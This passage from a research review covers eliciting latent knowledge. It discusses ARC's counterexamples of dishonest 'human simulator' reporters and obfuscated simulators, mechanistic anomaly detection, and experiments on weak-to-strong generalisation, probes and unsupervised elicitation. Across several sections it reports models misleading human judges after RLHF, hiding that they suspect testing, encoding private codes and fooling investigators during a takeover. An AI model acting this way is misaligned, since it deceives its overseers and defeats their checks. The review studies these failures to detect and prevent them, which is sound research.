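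*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains models on a similar principle. One model describes a language model's internal state in words, another reconstructs the state from the description, and both are rewarded for accurate reconstruction. The descriptions grew more informative over training. In an audit of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, they revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers corroborated their findings with independent methods, which was necessary because the reward does not require a description to be true, and the two models could score just as well by using a private code.

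Other entrants tried to detect the simulator's model of human reasoning. If developers can easily turn a reporter into a good predictor of human behaviour, it probably contains such a model, and the loss can penalise it. The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is an *obfuscated* simulator, which gives the same answers through calculations too scrambled to adapt to another purpose. Cryptographers widely believe that one can scramble a program until its code reveals nothing beyond what its inputs and outputs reveal, and ARC thinks weaker scrambling would defeat these tests. Scrambling makes the simulator longer and slower, but if translation is difficult enough, the scrambled simulator is still shorter and faster than the translator.

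### How much the counterexamples prove

All of these counterexamples assume an ontology mismatch so large that translating the predictor's concepts takes far more bits or computation than simulating a person. Under that assumption, they show that the reporter with the lowest penalised loss can be dishonest. They do not show that such a mismatch is common, or that gradient descent would find the dishonest reporter even where the mismatch exists. Nobody has shown, for example, that ordinary training would produce a scrambled simulator when the penalty favours one.

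Several of the counterexamples to these penalties also need additional assumptions. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) gave prizes to the proposals for helping a second AI because beating the best versions required a substantive assumption, that a reporter can efficiently hide a code in its choice of story. Adam Jermyn, Nicholas Schiefer and others proposed compressing the predictor's state so that it could still answer questions but no longer revealed what people would see. A compressor could defeat this by storing a person's beliefs in place of the truth, but ARC was not sure that this was computationally feasible. It expected the best compressor to use something like direct translation in some places and something more like human simulation in others.

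The penalties therefore seem to give the translator an advantage in some cases, though none gives a guarantee. If they had to deploy a powerful system with little preparation, Christiano and colleagues would train many reporters with different penalties and data, and reject a plan if any of them reported tampering. A reporter that does well in training and then fails is most likely to fail by saying what a person would believe, so an alarming answer deserves attention even if only one reporter gives it. This reasoning no longer holds if training rewards reporters for being alarming or for disagreeing.

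Rejecting a plan whenever any reporter raises an alarm means rejecting more safe plans. If ten reporters each raise a false alarm about 1% of safe plans, independently, the developers reject 9.6% of safe plans. The method also needs at least one reporter that detects the tampering, and a mismatch severe enough to defeat one penalty may defeat the others. Christiano and colleagues thought this combination would plausibly work in practice for simple cases of ontology mismatch, but would almost certainly fail for large enough models that run their own learning or planning processes.

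### From consistent answers to the reasons for them

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues were most excited about examining *why* a reporter's answers are consistent. People expect a diamond that is in the room at minute 10 to be there at minute 11. A translator's answers may follow this pattern because one neuron in the predictor represents the diamond at minute 10 and connects strongly to another that represents it at minute 11. A simulator's answers follow it because the simulator searches for stories that people would find consistent, which would be the wrong kind of reason. But ARC had no definition of a "reason" and called the idea vague.

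In November 2022, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* applied the idea directly to the predictor, without training a reporter. In this method, called mechanistic anomaly detection, the developers collect situations in which the diamond appears safe and really is. They try to explain, in terms of the predictor's weights, why it forecasts a visible diamond in these cases. For each new plan, they test whether the same explanation accounts for the forecast.

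The test could catch even a thief who replaces the diamond with an atom-for-atom copy. Normally the picture stays the same because the diamond's atoms are in a stable arrangement that withstands small disturbances. In the theft the disturbance is enormous, and the picture stays the same only because somebody designed the copy to match. A commenter on the post, however, thought the typical important case is one where people want to do something for unusual reasons. A new kind of lock might protect the diamond in a way the old explanation does not cover, and the test would flag that too.

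Nobody expects to prove why a large network behaves as it does, so the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has been trying to define a weaker kind of explanation, called a heuristic explanation. It estimates a network's behaviour from its weights, for instance by treating quantities as independent until someone points out a connection. At the end of 2022, ARC was working on defining these explanations, finding them, and using them to detect anomalies. It thought there was a good chance that finding them would be impossible.

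ARC (the Alignment Research Center) later set itself a more measurable goal, which was to predict a network's outputs better than one could by running it on random inputs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (November 2025) describes this shift, and its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (May 2026) reported success for a simple type of untrained network with random weights. Trained networks are harder, and according to Hilton's *AlgZoo* (2026), the largest model that ARC more or less fully understands in a collection of small trained networks has 32 parameters. ARC put substantial effort into one with 432 parameters and did not fully understand it.

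Some people who know the programme well have criticised it. Hilton (2025), in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, recommended a series of posts by David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, for readers interested in the objections. The discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raised the difficulty that an explanation has to cover a model's scheming, which may contribute nothing to the model's performance, without using up the explanation's capacity on everything else that contributes nothing. A participant who had returned to ARC replied that most of the questions had much clearer answers in 2026 than in 2025.

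In June 2026, Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), writing in a personal capacity, described ARC's current plan in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. Researchers would watch a network during training, record structure as it forms, use that record to estimate how often the network would behave catastrophically, and train it to lower the estimate. They would watch training because the finished weights alone might be too obfuscated to decipher. Winer lists mechanistic anomaly detection as optional and "mostly on the back burner", and says nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

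Paul Christiano returned to lead ARC in August 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) describes two bets behind the plan. He considers it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but less likely than not that finding explanations for neural networks is tractable. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

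Even success would leave part of the original problem unsolved. In the discussion of the post, Christiano suggests asking for the probability that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated an incident. That probability should rise when a model starts trying to take over, but it would stay low if the model could fool the investigators too, just as a human simulator answers "safe" when the footage is convincing enough. To fix this, developers would have to define the loss in terms of what causes their observations. Christiano believes mechanistic explanations would help, but ARC has done little recent work on this because he expects the main obstacle to be finding explanations at all.

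## What experiments on trained models show

In 2021, Christiano proposed experiments to test how far honest answers generalise beyond the questions people can check. Researchers have since tested whether trained networks copy their labellers' mistakes, whether a network that answers falsely still represents the truth, and whether anyone can find the truth inside a network without using labels. Few of these researchers set out to build a human simulator, so we first need to know what would count as one.

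### What a human simulator would look like in the data

A model can give the same wrong answer as its labeller without simulating the labeller. Training may have destroyed the knowledge it needed to answer correctly, or the model may have kept that knowledge and changed its answer for some other reason.

| What training did | Do the model's internal numbers still separate true from false? | What does the model answer when a new trick fools the labeller? |
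|---|---|---|
| Destroyed the knowledge | No | Anything, since it no longer has the facts |
| Taught it a few exceptions | Yes | The truth |
| Taught it to go along with certain requests | Yes | The truth if someone asks plainly |
| Taught it to simulate the labeller | Yes | The labeller's false answer |

Only the last column separates a simulator from a model that has learned a few exceptions. Filling it in requires a kind of mistake that did not occur in training, and evidence that the model represents the correct answer internally. Another test is to keep the facts the same and change what the labeller can see, which should change the simulator's answer but not the direct translator's. Most published experiments do only part of this.

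### Students that outperform their supervisors

The best-known experiments put a weak model in the labeller's place. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, fine-tuned a small language model on true labels for a task, which means that they trained it further after it had learned from a large body of text. They used it to label new examples, mistakes included, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. They also fine-tuned the larger model on true labels, to see how well it could do. Their main measure is the performance gap recovered:

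PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the model trained on true labels 90%, the PGR is 50%. A student that reproduces its supervisor's answers has a PGR of zero.

The models came from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, which is now several generations old. The tasks were 22 language benchmarks, chess puzzles, and predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting. On the language benchmarks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap, but on preference prediction students usually recovered only about 10%.

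So the students did not simply become copies of their supervisors, although the training loss rewarded copying. This does not refute the argument that predictable errors favour a simulator, because that argument concerns the reporter with the lowest loss, and the students saw limited data only a few times. Burns and colleagues expect that unlimited data would produce perfect imitation and a PGR of zero.

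The students also copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy on the true answers often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training set. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR on the language benchmarks by 15 percentage points, but finding that moment requires the true labels. Students also agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. A student that answered everything correctly would agree with a 70%-accurate supervisor 70% of the time, so higher agreement means that both sometimes gave the same wrong answer. Some of these shared errors may have come from questions that were hard for both models, but that would not explain why accuracy fell during training.

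More surprisingly, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to learn them. Yudkowsky expected the opposite in the long run, since a more capable AI can predict its labellers better. But these supervisors were small neural networks, and the students had been trained on a great deal of text about how people go wrong, not on text about how such networks do. Burns and colleagues list this as a major difference between their experiments and the problem they care about, and warn that it may make their results look too good.

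### When the supervisor is easy to predict

To test whether the predictability of a supervisor's mistakes matters, Burns and colleagues built supervisors whose mistakes were easier or harder to learn. In one experiment, both supervisor and student were simple classifiers that read the internal numbers of a language model answering science questions. The supervisor could read only some of the numbers available to the student, so the student could reproduce its answers exactly. Students trained this way were hardly more accurate than their supervisors. When the experimenters replaced the supervisor's mistakes with the same number of random ones, students became much more accurate than their labels.

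Another experiment kept the error rate constant and changed which labels were wrong. When the wrong labels belonged to the longest questions, the student soon learned the pattern. When the errors were random, its accuracy often improved throughout training.

In the most extreme test, the experimenters made imitation trivial by giving away the supervisor's label in every question, with an added sentence such as "I think this is incorrect. What do you think?" The average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2%. The students had the same knowledge as before and could have ignored the sentence, but repeating the label fitted the training data better.

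This is the clearest demonstration that training can select imitation over knowledge when imitation is easy enough. However, the model's input contained the answer, so it did not have to simulate anybody, whereas a reporter in the vault example would have to infer the labeller's beliefs from the footage. The easier that inference is for a model, the more similar the two cases are, and it might be quite easy for a model trained on human writing.

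In the ordinary experiments, Burns and colleagues improved results by adding a loss term that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student copied fewer mistakes. The new loss measures more than agreement with the labels, so the argument that the simulator fits best does not directly apply to it. When the question included the supervisor's label, though, the average PGR was only about 5% even with the extra term, and the uncertainty range included zero.

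Later research has mostly tried to explain why students improve on their supervisors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists the usual explanations: the student can represent more than its supervisor, its training restricts it more heavily, or training stops before it has learned all of the supervisor's errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) combines theory with experiments on language models and advises against training the student for too long, because the student may overfit the weak labels.

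*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) explains which mistakes a student corrects by how the two models represent the task. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) tests the idea that the student and supervisor know different things, using 12 pairs of openly available models and 15 language tasks. This difference could explain how a student that is right 60% of the time might reach 75% after learning from a supervisor that is right 70% of the time.

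Several of these explanations, like the one that Li and Cai give, depend on a limit that developers might not want to keep.

### Teaching a model one mistake or ten

Researchers in education sometimes want a model to make human mistakes, for example to give trainee teachers a simulated pupil. In *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how models learn such mistakes. They wrote a program that generates linear equations with worked solutions, some correct and some containing a known misconception. A common one is multiplying only the first term in a bracket, so that 3(2x + 5) becomes 6x + 5. They first trained three small language models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, until each solved at least 90% of the equations correctly.

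A model trained on a single misconception learned the mistake but applied it too widely, failing on equations that a pupil with that misconception would have solved easily. Adding correct solutions to the training data, as few as one for every four wrong ones, largely fixed this, and the model still made the mistake on equations where the misconception applies.

By contrast, training on ten misconceptions together, with 100 to 800 examples of each, taught the models to reproduce the mistakes while raising their accuracy when asked for correct solutions from 93% to 98%. Liu and colleagues suggest that seeing many kinds of error helped the models tell right from wrong reasoning, though they did not test this explanation.

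Some wrong answers from the model with a single misconception suggest that training damaged its ability to solve equations. This makes it a poor human simulator, because a simulator makes a mistake only where the person would. The model with ten misconceptions comes closer to containing both a human simulator and an honest reporter, since it can give the human error or the right answer depending on the request. Learning to predict people's mistakes therefore need not destroy the knowledge that an honest reporter would use. But in the vault, no instruction would switch a human simulator to reporting the truth.

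The form of the labels also mattered a lot. When the training data contained only the final wrong answers, without the steps, the models reproduced fewer than 30% of the mistakes even after 1,600 examples, and fewer than 1% for some misconceptions. This is mildly encouraging, since labels for the vault would also be final answers. But a model has to learn a whole wrong procedure to predict a pupil's wrong number, whereas a vault labeller only chooses between "safe" and "gone", and it may be far easier to predict that she will trust the picture.

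Ross and Andreas (2025), in *Learning to Make Mistakes*, likewise report that language models are much worse at simulating pupils' errors than at solving the problems correctly. They trained models on invented misconceptions, giving more weight to cases where a misconception reproduced the wrong answer it was invented to explain. This improved the models' accuracy at simulating pupils by up to 9%. Imitating a particular person's reasoning seems to be a skill that needs its own training, at least for models of this kind. Training on a lot of human writing may therefore not be enough for a model to simulate its labellers well.

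### Training for approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes answers better or only more convincing. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. Each learned from an automatic reward that stood in for human judgement, which the programming model earned by passing the two simplest tests. The researchers then asked 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each.

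| Task and reward | Rise in human approval (points) | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward learned from judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward learned from general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs hardly became more correct. The trained model invented more plausible evidence for its wrong answers, and its wrong programs often passed every test the judges wrote. When the experimenters rewarded true correctness instead, the models improved and misled people far less often.

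However, these figures are poor evidence of how strong the effect is. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and attributed much of the result to major bugs, which made the training unrealistic and the reward easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no support for the original claims. They do not dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

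Even without the bugs, the experiment would not have shown that the model was a human simulator. A model that argues well for a wrong answer may not represent the right one internally, and these models had only about 7 billion parameters. To rule this out, researchers would have to find the right answer inside the model.

### Knowledge behind a false answer

The usual tool for this is a probe, a small classifier used to predict from a network's internal numbers whether a statement is true. Wen and colleagues tried one on their trained model, and it did little better than chance, although a similar probe had almost perfectly detected deliberately planted bad code in another model. That could mean that the model did not represent its answers as false, or that the probe measured the wrong thing.

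Burns and colleagues got a clearer result when they trained student models on a supervisor's flawed labels, which made the truth easier to find inside the students. On a selection of language benchmarks, a probe trained on true labels was right 72% of the time when it read a student that had not yet seen the supervisor's labels. After the student had trained on those labels, a new probe was right 78% of the time, which was more accurate than the student's own answers. Full training on true labels gave 82%. But training the probes required true labels, which developers would not have for a question that nobody can answer.

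In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2024), Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever "Bob" appeared in the question, and to answer correctly otherwise. This let them train a probe on questions where the model was truthful and test it on questions where it was not. Their best probe recovered 89% of the difference in performance between the two kinds of question, or 75% when the test questions were harder than the training ones.

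Training encourages a quirky model to keep information about the truth, because the model still has to answer correctly when Bob is absent. A human simulator always answers as a person would, so its training includes no such questions. In the vault, the predictor keeps this information because its forecasts depend on it. The experiment is therefore a fair analogy for knowledge that survives behind a false report, but it does not show that all training on false answers preserves knowledge. Bob's name also gave the model an obvious cue to err, which footage of a convincing fake would not.

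Experiments on measurement tampering more closely resemble the vault example. In 2023, Roger and colleagues built four text datasets in which several measurements are supposed to show whether something happened. The measurements can all look positive either because it did happen or because they were tampered with. A model learns to predict the measurements, and the task is to use what it has learned to tell these cases apart. Roger and colleagues' methods beat simple alternatives on most of the datasets but fell short of the best achievable performance. This suggests that, in these datasets, a model that predicts misleading measurements can contain usable information about the tampering, although extracting it is not automatic.

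More recently, in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested widely used models on 300 false statements, presenting each in two ways. In one, the model saw only the statement. In the other, the statement was part of a routine task, with instructions that described the output and discouraged unrequested comments. For example, a user might ask for a short press release and include a wrong date. They counted how often a model that corrected the statement on its own let it pass in the task.

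| Model | Corrected the bare statement | Corrected it within a task | Corrections lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 10.0% | 89.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 13.7% | 82.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 68.3% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.7% | 79.7% | 19.3% |

Newer models have since replaced most of these. Each statement came with up to ten versions of the task, so the last column seems to measure how easily some wording suppresses a correction, rather than how often an average request does.

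Chen and colleagues examined 134 false statements that Qwen3.5-9B had corrected when they appeared alone but not when they appeared within a task, to find out whether the model still registered the error. The model's internal representation of the false words was almost identical in both cases, and so was the probability it assigned to them. But because the words were the same, their representations might match even if the model had not registered that they were false.

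Their attempt to restore the corrections provides a better argument. They calculated the average difference between the model's internal states when it corrected a statement and when it let one pass, then added this average to the model's state while it was writing. This raised the share of corrections from 0% to 58.2%. One fixed adjustment can hardly contain the facts about hundreds of different errors, so the model must have had them already.

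These models could state the truth when someone presented the claim alone, but withheld it because of the form of the task. A human simulator's answers would instead depend on what a person would believe. Part of the effect may be ordinary obedience, since the user had discouraged extra comments. The high scores on the bare statements also show that these models do not simply repeat the false beliefs of whoever is talking to them. A model simulating a well-informed person could still get these scores, because such a person would have corrected the same statements.

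### Finding truth without labels

If the truth is inside a model, perhaps it has properties that let developers find it without any labels. One such property is consistency. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method from 2022, takes a statement and completes it in two ways, once as true and once as false. It then looks for a probe whose outputs p⁺ and p⁻ for the two versions make

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

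as small as possible. The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to one, and the second requires the probe to be confident. The method never uses the true answers, except to decide which end of the probe's scale means "true".

Other features besides truth have these properties. If every question mentions a professor's opinion, a probe that outputs 1 for the version the professor agrees with and 0 for the other makes the expression exactly zero, even if the professor is always wrong. In 2023, Farquhar and colleagues showed that, in practice, CCS can find whether a statement agrees with a character in the prompt instead of whether it is true. This is a problem for a developer worried about human simulators, because a person's beliefs may be as consistent as the truth.

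Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried to improve on CCS with a second property. If a set of labels follows a single concept that the model understands, the model should be able to predict each label from all the others. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), looks for the labels that maximise

α × Σᵢ ln P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − (number of contradictions),

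where xᵢ is a question and yᵢ its label. The search starts from about eight random labels, adds or revises one at a time and repairs contradictions as it goes. It sometimes accepts a change that lowers the score, so as not to get stuck. The developers then train the model on the labels it has found.

| Task | Training on true labels | ICM, no labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school maths problem right? | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
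| Is this answer to a question about common misconceptions right? | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | 79.7% | – |

The second row matters most for human simulation because its questions concern things that many people get wrong. A model that simulated an average person would have done badly on them. The third row goes beyond what people can do reliably, since human judges were right only about 60% of the time. In both tasks, a search without labels found something close to the truth rather than a popular belief about it.

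However, ICM finds only concepts that are already prominent in the model. When the experimenters secretly preferred poems that mention the sun, ICM did no better than chance at predicting which poems they liked. If "what a viewer would believe about the diamond" is more prominent in a model than "where the diamond is", ICM may find the viewer's belief instead of the diamond's location.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of confusion in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They showed Llama models two solutions to a maths problem and asked which was better, after mentioning that a professor had given one of the answers, which they picked at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one of the solutions, which is probably less prominent to the model, usually changed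 accuracy by less than 5 points. In another test, they asked whether political statements were factually correct. Nearly every method sorted the statements more by political leaning than by factual correctness.

The experiments did not include ICM itself, because it takes a lot of compute, but they did include a lighter method that gives labels of similar accuracy. None of the methods tested fine-tunes the model on the labels it has found, so ICM's best results might be more robust than these. Still, a developer without true answers to compare with would have no obvious way to notice a failure, because labels that follow the professor look just as coherent as labels that follow the truth.

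In another of their tests, the models had to pick out malicious sequences of computer commands after seeing examples that were all, or 99%, harmless, much like records from a vault where almost every night is uneventful. Canavan and colleagues scored each method by how often it ranked a random malicious sequence as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. None of the methods that learned from these examples exceeded 0.75. The researchers also tested the methods on a mixture of maths problems and political opinions that have no right answer. The methods were about as confident about the opinions as about the maths, so their confidence would do little to help spot questions outside a model's knowledge. Combining several methods helped in some tests, but not reliably.

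### True labels for easy questions

ARC's baseline relies on the hope that a reporter trained on easy questions will stay honest on harder ones. Some experiments test this using labels with no known errors, so copying mistakes from the labels cannot explain a failure.

Burns and colleagues trained models on the correct moves for easy chess puzzles. The models improved at puzzles somewhat harder than the training ones, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than before, and sometimes slightly worse. On the language benchmarks, large models trained on easy questions often did well on the rest, though training on harder questions generally helped.

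Canavan and colleagues got a more striking result by training a probe on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger, then using it to detect the malicious commands. The probe scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, far above the methods that had learned from mostly harmless examples, but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter model. Something the larger model represents about true and false statements evidently carried over from arithmetic to computer security. If honesty regularly generalised this far, ARC's baseline would look much more promising. But the same kind of probe also tracked political leaning when the experimenters wanted it to track facts.

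The chess result does not count as human simulation either. Models trained on easy puzzles may fail at hard ones just because they lack skill, and nothing suggests that these models were predicting what a person would play.

### The limits of tests with known answers

Scoring any of these methods requires an answer key written by someone who knew enough to write it. A model that simulates that person would get the same score as a direct translator. A score of 90.9% on common misconceptions therefore rules out a simulator of the people who hold them, but not a simulator of the people who wrote the test. The blog posts are a partial exception because readers could not identify the authors, though the authors could identify themselves.

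The tests also use concepts that appear often in human writing, such as a correct sum or a dangerous command. ARC feared a predictor whose concepts are so foreign that translating them takes more work than simulating a person. If different minds tend to arrive at similar concepts, such predictors may be rare, but a test on school maths cannot measure how rare they are. Burns and colleagues did one experiment with models trained only on images, without category labels. The supervisor, an older image classifier, was right 56.6% of the time. The better of two students trained on its labels reached 64.2%, compared with 74.9% when trained on true labels. The students had therefore acquired useful knowledge without seeing the answers, but the categories were still ordinary human ones.

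These studies also did not search for inputs on which the reporter fails. In the vault, searching for plans that get good answers from the reporter can unintentionally find plans it is wrong about. A reporter that is wrong about one plan in a thousand would pass most of these tests and could still wrongly approve the plan that is carried out.

The results count against expecting human simulation by default. If training produced a simulator whenever the labels allowed one, students should usually have ended up close to their supervisors, as they did when the question revealed the supervisor's label. Instead, they recovered part of the performance gap in almost every setting, and larger students copied fewer mistakes. Methods that used no labels also found the truth on several tasks where people often make mistakes. None of this contradicts ARC, which claimed only that the failure is possible.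 But the failure is probably less likely in models like today's than the argument from training loss alone would suggest.

The size of the reduction depends on whether the results carry over to human labellers. Burns and colleagues suggested testing this by having third-grade pupils supervise the strongest available models. A language model can probably predict children's mistakes better than those of a small neural network, and the experimenters would still know the right answers.
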